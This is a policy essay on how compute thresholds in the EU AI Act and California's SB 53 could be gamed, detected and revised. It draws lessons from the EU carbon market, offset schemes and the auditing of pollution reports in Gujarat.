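There is a case for letting companies choose their auditors. An auditor needs months to understand a developer's systems, and a new auditor each year would have to start over. Few people have the skills, and some of them have worked for the companies they would audit. A well-known audit firm also has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with a few large firms, but point to recent American experience, including the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, as evidence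 that it isn't enough. They suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work is complicated. This would give auditors time to learn a developer's systems while still preventing the company from dismissing them for an unwelcome report.

The small number of AI developers makes auditor independence more important. An auditor with five clients paying similar fees would lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them.

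### Who would notice a false figure

The AI rules have the same weakness as Gujarat's old system, since companies supply the numbers and will probably hire most of the people who check them. Developers just above a threshold have the most to gain from lying, because a small understatement could go unnoticed within the 30% margin. A developer at 5 × 10^25 FLOP couldn't escape the EU's extra duties by using the legal exclusions. It could do so by lying, but it would have to hide four-fifths of its compute from its own staff as well as the Commission, and risk a very large fine.

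No regulator has publicly accused a developer of understating its training compute, but that would be stronger evidence of honesty if the reports were independently checked. In Gujarat, official audits showed few plants breaking the particulate limit, but engineers who took a second sample found more violations.

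## Judging whether a gamed metric still works

A policy can work despite a good deal of cheating. In its early years, the EU's carbon market had too many allowances, a price that fell to zero and many doubtful offset credits, yet most studies find that it cut emissions. Whether AI thresholds could work despite as much cheating depends on why the carbon market worked, and on whether harm from AI adds up the way tonnes of CO2 do.

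### A bad start for the EU's carbon market

The EU's carbon market opened in 2005 with a three-year pilot. Governments gave about 12,000 power stations and factories allowances to emit roughly 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, almost half of the EU's total. *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) notes that nobody had reliable records of what these plants had emitted before, which encouraged companies to exaggerate. A plant that claimed 1.2 million tonnes but emitted 1 million could end up with 200,000 free allowances to sell.

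In April 2006 it became clear that plants were emitting less than their allowances covered. The allowance price, which had climbed above €30, fell by half (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*). Companies could not save pilot allowances for the next period, so by the end of 2007 an allowance was worth essentially nothing and a plant could emit another tonne almost for free.

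The price recovered to about €30 in 2008, when a stricter second period began. Then the financial crisis cut industrial output, which reduced demand for allowances. They traded at €8 to €15 for most of the second period and at around €5 for several years after 2013.

Plants could also hand in offset credits from the Kyoto schemes instead of allowances. They used about a billion credits between 2008 and 2012, by the European Commission's count, many of them from factories that destroyed HFC-23. Each credit freed an allowance that the plant could sell or keep. By 2013 companies held about two billion spare allowances, more than all the plants in the scheme emitted in a year. The EU no longer accepts these credits.

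### How much the scheme cut emissions

The Commission puts emissions from the power stations and factories in the scheme at about half their 2005 level. Some of that fall would have happened without the scheme, because factories closed in the recession, governments subsidised wind and solar power, and industry had been getting more efficient for years. If a group of plants went from 100 tonnes to 80 but would have reached 90 anyway, the scheme accounts for 10 tonnes, a cut of 11% against the 90. Nobody can observe the 90, just as nobody can observe the baseline for an offset credit, but here researchers estimate it afterwards and have no credits to sell.

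Bayer and Aklin modelled how emissions in the sectors of each country's economy outside the scheme had moved with economic growth and with shared shocks such as the financial crisis. They then fitted the same model to the covered sectors in the years before the scheme, and projected what those sectors would have emitted without it. Counting from 2005, actual emissions were 8.1% below the projection (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 13.2%). Counting from 2008, they were 11.5% below it (5.4% to 16.9%). Bayer and Aklin estimate that the scheme prevented 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions from 2008 to 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions in those years.

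Two checks support their finding. Transport emissions, which the scheme did not cover, showed no such fall, and the effect did not appear when they pretended that the scheme had begun a few years earlier or later than 2008. But when they examined energy, metals, minerals and chemicals separately, emissions were 20–25% below the projection in each, about twice the figure for the scheme as a whole. Those four industries produce most of the scheme's emissions, so the two results are hard to reconcile, and the size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on how one builds the projection.

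Colmer and colleagues go further and call evaluating such a scheme from national or sectoral totals "a futile exercise", because so much else changed at the same time. For example, subsidised wind farms took business from power stations but not from lorries. But Bayer and Aklin got similar results when they allowed for renewable electricity, which answers part of this criticism.

Colmer and colleagues compared individual French manufacturers instead. The scheme covers boilers, furnaces and similar plants with a capacity of at least 20 megawatts, so a company with one 25-megawatt plant and one 5-megawatt plant is regulated, while a company with two 15-megawatt plants is not, although both total 30 megawatts. The researchers paired each regulated company with a similar unregulated one in the same industry and tracked how the gap between them changed relative to 2000, when companies did not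 yet know what the scheme would look like. Relative to their partners, the regulated companies cut emissions by 14% in the pilot period and 16% in the second period, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. They seem to have done so mainly by investing in cleaner equipment.

In 2000 the regulated company in each pair still typically emitted about 2.6 times as much as its partner. But the two groups' emissions moved together until 2005 and then separated, as one would expect if the scheme was the cause. By this estimate the scheme explains 28–47% of the fall in industrial emissions over the period. The result may not hold everywhere, since similar studies found a cut in Norway but none in Germany.

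*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 80 studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes around the world, each of which compared emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the price. At least 17 of the schemes cut emissions substantially soon after they began. The researchers estimate the cuts at 5–21%, or 4–15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. In *Carbon pricing works*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, they concede that their data do not cover the recent steep rise in carbon prices and that the field's methods need improvement.

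Green (2021), in *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?*, reviewed 37 studies and reached a less favourable conclusion. She found cuts of mostly 0–2% a year, and 0–1.5% a year for the EU's scheme. Part of the disagreement is about units. If each year's cut adds to the last, 1.5% a year comes to about 11% over eight years, close to Bayer and Aklin's figure. But Green's range also includes no effect. The scheme probably cut covered emissions by about a tenth in its first decade, a worthwhile reduction but much smaller than the raw fall suggests.

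### Why a cap can survive cheating

Bayer and Aklin argue that companies considered future prices, even when the current price of €5 looked too low to change much. A power station lasts for decades, and EU law gave companies good reason to expect the scheme to continue and get stricter, so a company planning a new plant in 2010 had to think about the price in 2030. Companies that cut emissions also need fewer allowances, which pushes the price down. A low price can therefore mean either that the scheme is working or that governments issued too many allowances.

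The doubtful credits do not reduce these estimates either, because the studies start from what European plants actually emitted, which already includes any extra tonnes the credits allowed. Without a billion credits, the scheme would have been stricter, since companies would have had fewer spare allowances and more reason to cut emissions. Production that moved abroad would be a stronger reason to lower the estimates. Bayer and Aklin cannot rule this out, so they treat their figure as an upper limit for the effect on world emissions.

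Offset markets had many of the same problems and a much worse record. One difference is that a capped scheme has a fixed total of allowances, which falls every year. If a steel company wins a larger free share by lobbying, it gains money, but other companies get fewer allowances and the total is unaffected. A forest project that inflates its baseline creates new permission to emit. The pilot period was more like an offset market, because each government proposed its own national total, and companies could push it up by exaggerating their emissions.

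Whether participation is compulsory also matters. Every plant that meets the criteria must surrender an allowance for each tonne it emits or pay a penalty, while forest owners join an offset scheme only when the baseline suits them. A plant also reports emissions that physically occurred, so a verifier can check them against fuel bills. Those verified figures showed within a year and a half that the pilot had too many allowances, in time for a stricter second period. Researchers needed years of work with satellite images to expose the problems with the forest baselines.

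### A filter has no total

AI thresholds have only measurement in common with emissions trading, and only in part, because regulators rely on developers' own records. No law caps the total compute developers may use, and nobody has to surrender an allowance for each operation.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a real cap on the computation that companies use to run their models. A regulator would issue tradable allowances, and efficient companies could sell their surplus. The aim is to save energy and help universities and small firms compete, whereas Christoph's permits, described earlier, are meant to reduce risk. A cap is better suited to limiting energy use than to limiting danger. Each extra kilowatt-hour from a gas plant adds to emissions, but a thousand harmless chatbots can use far more compute than one model that helps someone make a weapon.

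An emissions cap works if emissions are lower than they would otherwise have been. A compute threshold selects which models regulators examine, so it works only if it catches the models that need attention and the examination makes them safer.

### The argument over crude filters

Heim and Koessler made an early case for a compute filter in 2024. They argued that a threshold should alert the regulator and make companies spend enough on understanding their own models. It can also trigger precautions, as long as a company may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. For this first look, it matters more that a metric is easy to measure early than that it is exact. The number of users might better predict how many people a failure would affect, but nobody knows it before release.

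They advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later training then added little to a language model's compute. That reason is now out of date, because later training soon added more compute in reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI developer Cohere, made the opposing case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Erben and colleagues summarise it, she argues that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, that small models often beat larger ones, that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold has a clear scientific justification, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date.

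Erben and colleagues concede much of this. Their main reply is that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can also designate a model below it. That is a fair answer for a small model that is already widely discussed, but a much weaker one for a small model that nobody has noticed, because the threshold is meant to help the Commission notice models.

They also say compute thresholds would fail altogether if developers kept improving an old base model with methods that need little computation, because capabilities would rise while the compute totals hardly moved. In 2025, they saw no sign of this. GPT-5's smaller training run looks like a step in that direction, though perhaps a temporary one.

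Meyers and colleagues object that a simple threshold leads companies and officials to spend their effort working out whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP instead of whether it is dangerous. They accept that the threshold was useful at the start, since it gave the AI Office a first list of models without long arguments over definitions, but they expect it to matter less as the office gains experience. EU merger law still needs its simple turnover thresholds because companies in every industry merge. Few companies train leading AI models, so the office could judge each model on its merits. This is persuasive for developers the office already knows, but the office would still need some way to spot new ones.

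The EU also uses its compute threshold for more than initial screening. The developer of a model above the threshold takes on the full duties at once, and the act lets it argue for an exemption only "exceptionally". Heim and Koessler thought that compute alone should not determine a developer's final obligations. Following that advice would mean making it easier to exempt harmless models.

### Covering 18 models out of 20

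Suppose 20 models are dangerous enough to need oversight, a threshold catches 18 of them, and oversight halves the expected harm from each model it covers. If each model would cause one unit of harm without oversight, the rule covers 90% of the harm and reduces the total from 20 units to 11. A regulator could accept that, just as the EU could accept a carbon market that missed some factories.

Now suppose that one of the 20 would cause 1,000 units and the others still cause one each:

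| Case | Models covered | Share of harm covered | Harm after oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model causes 1 unit | 18 of 20 | 90% | 11 of 20 units |
| One causes 1,000 units and the rule catches it | 18 of 20 | 99.8% | 510.5 of 1,019 units |
| One causes 1,000 units and the rule misses it | 18 of 20 | 1.8% | 1,010 of 1,019 units |

If the two missing models were a random pair, the worst model would have a one-in-ten chance of being among them. Average coverage would still be 90%, but neither possible outcome would match that average, because the worst model would be either covered or missed.

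The pair is not random, though. Compute and capability tend to rise together, so the most capable models are usually far above the threshold, which improves the odds. But a dangerous model below the threshold must have become dangerous in some unusual way. It may have been trained using a strong teacher model, in which case Meyers and colleagues think it probably inherits that model's risks, or it may specialise in something like biology. Its developer may also have lied about the compute. It is hard to say how much these cases offset that improvement.

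Some AI harms accumulate gradually, as climate damage does. A factory that escapes the carbon market adds only its own emissions to the total. Similarly, if a threshold misses two of 20 chatbots that help with fraud, more people lose money, but a regulator can count the complaints and adjust the rule the next year. California's law, however, is aimed at single catastrophic incidents, and a regulator can't wait for one to happen before finding out that the threshold was in the wrong place. The carbon market's record is therefore least reassuring about the harms that AI thresholds are mainly meant to prevent.

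### What developers have done differently

It is much harder to show that AI thresholds have changed anyone's behaviour. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several others signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, a voluntary way to show that they meet the act's duties, while Meta refused. But OpenAI and Meta had both published risk frameworks before those duties began, so having a framework doesn't prove that a developer wrote it because of the threshold. Showing an effect would require evidence that developers now test more, or fix more of what they find, than they would have done without the law.

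The effects of limits on chips are clearer. Nvidia redesigned its products to fit under the American export limits, and Bornstein and Bedi argue that the same limits pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to save compute. But if Bornstein and Bedi are right, a rule about hardware helped push developers to get more capability from each operation, which makes compute thresholds for models less reliable.

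Researchers could try to copy the French study by pairing models just above 10^25 FLOP with similar models just below it, and comparing how much outside testing each group received before and after August 2025. Colmer and colleagues started with 252 regulated companies and found suitable matches for 149. AI has far fewer developers, and many of them train models on both sides of the threshold under a single safety policy, so the unregulated group would partly follow the regulated group's rules.

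### Looking for a cluster below the limit

Gaming could also show up in how models are distributed around a compute threshold. Without a rule, the number of models should change smoothly as compute increases. If developers are avoiding the rule, there should be more models than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Many French labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that suspiciously many French firms stop at 49. The auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat had the same pattern, with far too many just inside the legal limit.

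Suppose a law sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Without the law, 20 new models would fall between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and 16 between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. If researchers count 30 and 6, about ten models seem to have moved below the threshold. The researchers would then check for the same pattern at a number with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^24, and in the years before the law. If the pattern appears only at 10^25, and only after developers knew about the threshold, that would be good evidence that they had responded to it.

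It would not show how the developers had responded. Some might have trained less and accepted a weaker model, which serves the law's purpose. Others might have moved computation into something the Commission doesn't count, or reported a false figure. Test scores would help separate these cases. If the ten models perform like others trained with twice as much compute, that would be grounds for asking their developers why, though the reason could be better methods.

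Epoch AI's public database is the obvious source, but it could reveal only a large cluster because there may be too few models near the threshold in any one year. With nine models instead of 36, the expected split would be five below and four above, and seven or more would fall below by chance about one time in six.

The figures are also imprecise. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the estimate for a developer that stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily fall anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. The estimates are more accurate when a developer publishes its model's size and training data, but a developer with something to hide is unlikely to do that. And because Epoch AI's training totals leave out fine-tuning, a model just below the legal limit may appear to be well below it.

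Release dates can also be misleading. Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP, came out in February 2025, a month after the US government revoked an order that made developers report models of that size. Training runs on this scale take months, so xAI must have started while the order was still in force, rather than waiting for it to be revoked, as the release date might suggest.

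In France, Colmer and colleagues similarly wanted to compare companies just above and just below 20 megawatts but couldn't, because nobody publishes the capacity of each plant. The Commission is in a better position than outside researchers because providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and hand the figure over on request, even for models below 10^25 FLOP. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, so the Commission would have to estimate their compute, but it could run the clustering test on the other figures without publishing any company's number. It should look hardest between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a model reported in that range could actually be over the limit, given the Commission's 30% margin of error. If an unusual number of reports fall in that range, the Commission could request those providers' chip logs first.

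## Keeping, repairing or replacing a threshold

If the Commission found a suspicious cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP, or decided the threshold was out of date, someone would still have to change the rule. Carbon regulators often knew about serious problems for years before they fixed them. How long they took depended partly on whether they already had the legal power to act.

### Three slow repairs

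In February 2007 the American lawyer Michael Wara calculated in the journal *Nature* that factories would earn about €4.7 billion from credits for destroying HFC-23, though destroying it would cost only about €100 million. In 2010 the campaign group CDM Watch published evidence that some factories were making extra gas so they could destroy it. The European Commission proposed a ban on these credits that November, and EU governments approved it two months later. The ban didn't need a new law, because a 2009 amendment to the EU's emissions trading directive already let the Commission restrict credits from particular kinds of project.

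Carbon traders and companies that held the credits wanted more time, and they got four extra months, which let plants use the credits until the end of April 2013. China's government also had a reason to object, since it took 65% of the revenue from HFC-23 credits earned in China.

The surplus of allowances in the EU's carbon market was harder to fix, because the Commission had no power to withdraw them. It reported on the problem in November 2012 and suggested delaying the sale of 900 million allowances as a stopgap. The European Parliament rejected this by 19 votes in April 2013, then accepted a revised version that July. The Commission proposed a permanent reserve in January 2014, and it became law in October 2015. Germany and Britain wanted the reserve to start in 2017, while Poland and other countries that relied on coal wanted to wait until 2021. They settled on January 2019. Poland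 voted against the law anyway and challenged it in court, but lost.

Under the version of the rules agreed in 2023, the reserve works as follows:

1. Each year the Commission adds up the spare allowances that companies hold.
2. If there are more than 1,096 million, it withholds 24% of that number from the auctions over the next 12 months. Between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds only the excess over 833 million.
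3. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve.
4. It cancels any allowances in the reserve above 400 million.

Suppose companies hold 1.5 billion spare allowances, and each year's new allowances would otherwise exactly match emissions. The Commission withholds 360 million in the first year, which leaves companies with 1.14 billion. It withholds about 274 million in the second year and 33 million in the third, which brings the surplus down to 833 million. Nobody has to vote on these amounts. The reserve was also easier to accept because it takes nothing from companies that already own allowances.

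Verra, the registry for voluntary credits, could change its rules without government permission. In September 2020, a study of 12 Brazilian forest projects by West and colleagues found that the developers had greatly exaggerated how much deforestation they prevented. Verra released its replacement method in November 2023, ten months after newspapers reported that most of its rainforest credits were probably worthless. It disputed the critics' findings while replacing the methods they criticised. Even then, projects had to wait for new risk maps of their region, and the credits Verra had already issued remained valid.

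| Repair | Published warning | Took effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on HFC-23 credits | February 2007 | May 2013 | 6 years 3 months |
| EU reserve for surplus allowances | November 2012 | January 2019 | 6 years 2 months |
| Verra's new deforestation method | September 2020 | November 2023, later for most projects | at least 3 years 2 months |

The length of these delays depends on which warning one counts from. The HFC-23 ban took about three years, counting from CDM Watch's evidence. The Commission's formal proposal for the ban took seven months to reach a final decision, using a legal power that already existed. Its proposal for the reserve, which had no such power behind it, took 21 months.

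A six-year delay would matter much more for a compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, it improves 729-fold in six years. A model that needed 10^25 FLOP at the start would then need about 1.4 × 10^22, well below even the Commission's 10^23 mark for general-purpose models.

### Who can change an AI threshold

The EU's lawmakers gave the European Commission the kind of power that made the HFC-23 ban possible. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators. It does this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers granted by a law. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The Commission has a duty to act, but it also decides when a change is necessary, so it can delay for a long time without clearly breaking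 the law.

The Commission can also designate a single model as having systemic risk without changing the threshold. An annex to the act lists the criteria it should consider, including the model's size, test results and number of users. A model can qualify through its impact as well as its capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. If at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to a model, the Commission presumes that it has a high impact on the market. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by alerting the Commission. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

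Designation suits the student model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP described earlier, or a reasoning model built on an older one with little extra compute. It could also be much faster than changing the threshold, but it is untested, with no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act's scientific panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, almost 16 months after the duties for these models began (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

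California's officials have much less power. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold, but only the legislature can change them. A bill that passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, so even an uncontested correction would take a year. The act also doesn't let officials designate a dangerous model below the threshold. New York and Illinois wrote 10^26 into their laws too. If only one state changed its number, developers would lose the benefit of a shared definition, which gives each legislature another reason to wait.

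Making thresholds hard to change has some advantages. A developer has to plan a large training run months ahead, and an official who can easily change the number can also change it to please a company. Legislators are at least publicly accountable for a bad decision. But California could keep the legislature in control and still act faster by letting the department's recommendation take effect unless the legislature rejected it within a few months.

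### The argument over raising the EU's number

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made the Commission reconsider its threshold. In Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown they could match leading models with less compute. He said that the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should supplement it with measures of capability. Having many models above the threshold would be a reason to raise it, while needing less compute to match leading models is a reason to lower it.

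Most of the public pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The French developer Mistral had trained a model with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Microsoft asked for, would have exempted that model.

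Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice, also supported revising the threshold. He and other experts wanted developers to have a way to rebut the classification. The act already lets developers argue for an exemption, but only in exceptional cases. The chairs had publicly suggested 10^26, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that the independent experts who helped draft the chapter asked for a higher threshold, far more staff at the AI Office and a new team to study future risks. A higher threshold could satisfy both the experts, who wanted close attention to fewer models, and France and Germany, which wanted lighter duties for their companies, but only if the AI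 Office got the staff.

*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) said that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP captured all the frontier models of the time. A first filter should do that, but the claim is true only if DeepSeek's R1 did not count as a frontier model. A threshold of 10^26 might have missed several others, since most of the best models in the years after GPT-4 probably used less compute than that.

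The Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, apparently the list it uses for designation. If it intends to raise the threshold, the criteria should have the higher priority, because it would depend more on designation to catch dangerous models that the new threshold exempted.

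Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update. The EU amended the AI Act that summer, but the consolidated text of 27 July keeps the threshold at 10^25. The Commission has since begun to enforce the rules. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about developers' security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. As far as is known, none of the requests was about a developer's compute total.

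The Commission has not asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models either, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A standard could have settled some disputes over what to count. No change to the threshold was known by December 2026, about 20 months after Regnier's comments. By the usual estimates, methods became about six times as efficient in that time, and the largest training runs grew about twelvefold. The HFC-23 ban took only seven months after the Commission formally proposed it, but no formal proposal to change this threshold is known.

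Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be defensible if the Commission first tested the strongest models between the current threshold and the new one, and designated any that needed oversight. Otherwise, the Commission would shorten the list of regulated models without knowing whether it had removed the right ones.

### Four alternatives

#### Regulating the company

A law could apply to companies that spend a lot on AI development, however they divide the work between models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and suggested a threshold of around $1 billion a year in research and development spending. Epoch AI and its co-writers at Google DeepMind also list company-level rules among the options, because such rules avoid arguments about which kinds of compute to count.

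The main advantage is that the company's duties would cover everything it trains. The company would gain nothing by assigning failed experiments to a different model, and the law would cover an unreleased teacher model as well as its students. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* suggests regulating developers or "model families" because two models may differ only by a small amount of fine-tuning, which may make testing both redundant. The EU's code already works partly this way. If a developer trains large, medium and small versions of a model and shows that the largest is safe, it has little more to do for the other two as long as it gives them similar safeguards.

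But a small company can train a dangerous model. If 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, as estimated, a company could train a model above the EU's current threshold for less than 1% of the proposed spending limit. The law would also have to define which operations count as part of a company, which has caused trouble in carbon accounting. A developer that spends $1.1 billion a year could move $200 million of work to a joint venture and fall below the limit.

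#### Separate limits on cost and compute

Casper, Bailey and Schreier would set one threshold for compute and another for cost, and apply the duties to any model that exceeds either. Some ways of improving a model use a lot of compute but little money, or the reverse. For example, text written by human experts is expensive but takes no compute to produce, while text written by a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute.

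Suppose a rule sets limits of 10^25 FLOP and $100 million. One developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP and pays experts $150 million to write training examples. Another uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and spends $20 million. The rule covers both developers if exceeding either limit is enough. New York's original bill required a model to exceed both its compute and cost limits, and a rule like that would exempt both developers.

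The main weakness of a cost limit is that companies can easily adjust the cost. A cloud company that trains models on its own chips can charge itself $80 million for computing time that would cost a customer $120 million. Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed limit of $100 million exempts larger training runs each year. In its *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft argues that the amount invested is an even less direct guide to capability than compute. That is a good reason not to use cost alone, but adding cost as a second trigger would still catch some models that the compute limit misses.

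#### Measuring capability

Microsoft would prefer to let developers choose tests of what a model can do instead of a compute threshold. Such tests would cover a strong model however its developer had trained it, and would exempt a weak model that used a lot of compute. But the option would appeal most to developers whose models did badly on the tests, much as forest owners joined California's offset scheme when its baseline suited them.

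The details of Microsoft's proposal show how much depends on the scoring rule. A draft of the code would have spared developers from repeating the safety process for a model derived from one that had already been through it. The new model had to score no higher than the original on every leading test of general ability. Microsoft thought it should be enough to score no higher in a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six:

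- general reasoning
- science and mathematics
- understanding images and space
- handling long documents
- acting independently and using tools
- advanced software engineering

A model could be much better than the original in the last two categories, which matter most for cyberattacks, and still pass Microsoft's test if it were no better in the other four. Its developer would still have to meet the draft's other conditions, including that the changes were not expected to increase general capabilities. A safer rule would be based on the category with the biggest improvement.

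#### Thresholds that expire

A law could also make its threshold expire after two or three years unless the regulator renewed or replaced it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier want regular updates, perhaps every three or six months, and an expiry date would give officials a reason to carry them out. Similarly, when the pilot allowances in the EU's carbon market expired at the end of 2007, most of the mistakes in the first limits disappeared with them, and governments had to set new limits.

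Officials might not agree on a replacement before the old threshold expires. Developers who disliked the rule could then escape it by delaying the decision, which is usually easier than winning a vote. The law should therefore specify what happens if officials do nothing. For example, the old threshold could stay in force until they choose a new one, and in the meantime every developer of a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would have to send the regulator its test results. Large developers would then have less to gain from delay, and the regulator would have better evidence for choosing the new threshold.

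A new law could combine the best parts of these alternatives by putting the main duties on companies with large AI budgets and letting a regulator designate individual models from smaller companies. Compute would then be an easy way to find developers the regulator didn't know about, a task it suits better than measuring danger.

### How to judge a draft rule

Someone reviewing a draft AI rule can check it with eleven questions:

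1. What harm is the number supposed to track, and how closely does it do so?
2. Which activities count, and can the developer choose between methods?
3. Does the rule count anything as zero, and if so, does someone else have to answer for it?
4. Can a developer reduce its duties by claiming to have avoided harm, and who sets the baseline?
5. Is the limit fixed or a ratio, and what will it exempt in three years?
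6. What can make a model more capable without raising the number?
7. Which companies and places are outside the rule, and how easily could the activity move there?
8. If test scores matter, who chooses the test and how to run it?
9. Who checks the developer's figures, and who chooses and pays the checker?
10. What evidence would show that the rule has changed what developers do?
11. Who can correct the number, how long would it take, and what happens if they do nothing?

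For the EU's threshold and California's, the answers are roughly these:

| Question | EU, 10^25 FLOP | California, 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | systemic risk, tracked loosely | catastrophic incidents, tracked loosely |
| 2. Counting | detailed but non-binding guidelines | later training counts, but the law is silent on synthetic data |
| 3. Zeros | a teacher's training, even if nobody assesses the teacher | teachers not mentioned, though many duties cover the whole company |
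| 4. Avoided harm | the developer argues, the Commission decides | the developer may set its own baseline in its risk plan |
| 5. Drift | fixed, so it exempts more capable models each year | the same |
| 6. Outside the count | reasoning and tools after release | the same |
| 7. Reach | models not offered in the EU | companies with low revenue escape the heavier duties |
| 8. Tests | no set score | large developers choose their own tests and thresholds |
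| 9. Checking | developers report, and the Commission can demand records | developers report, with no compulsory audit |
| 10. Evidence | the Commission could look for clusters in developers' records | developers don't have to file compute totals |
| 11. Correction | the Commission can amend or designate, with no deadline | yearly advice, then a new law |

California could improve its answer to the tenth question with little effort by requiring developers above 10^25 operations to file their compute totals confidentially with the state. The legislature would then have some evidence when the Department of Technology recommends keeping or changing the threshold. The EU mostly needs a deadline, such as a requirement that the Commission publish a decision on the threshold every six months. The Commission could still keep 10^25, but it would have to explain why.
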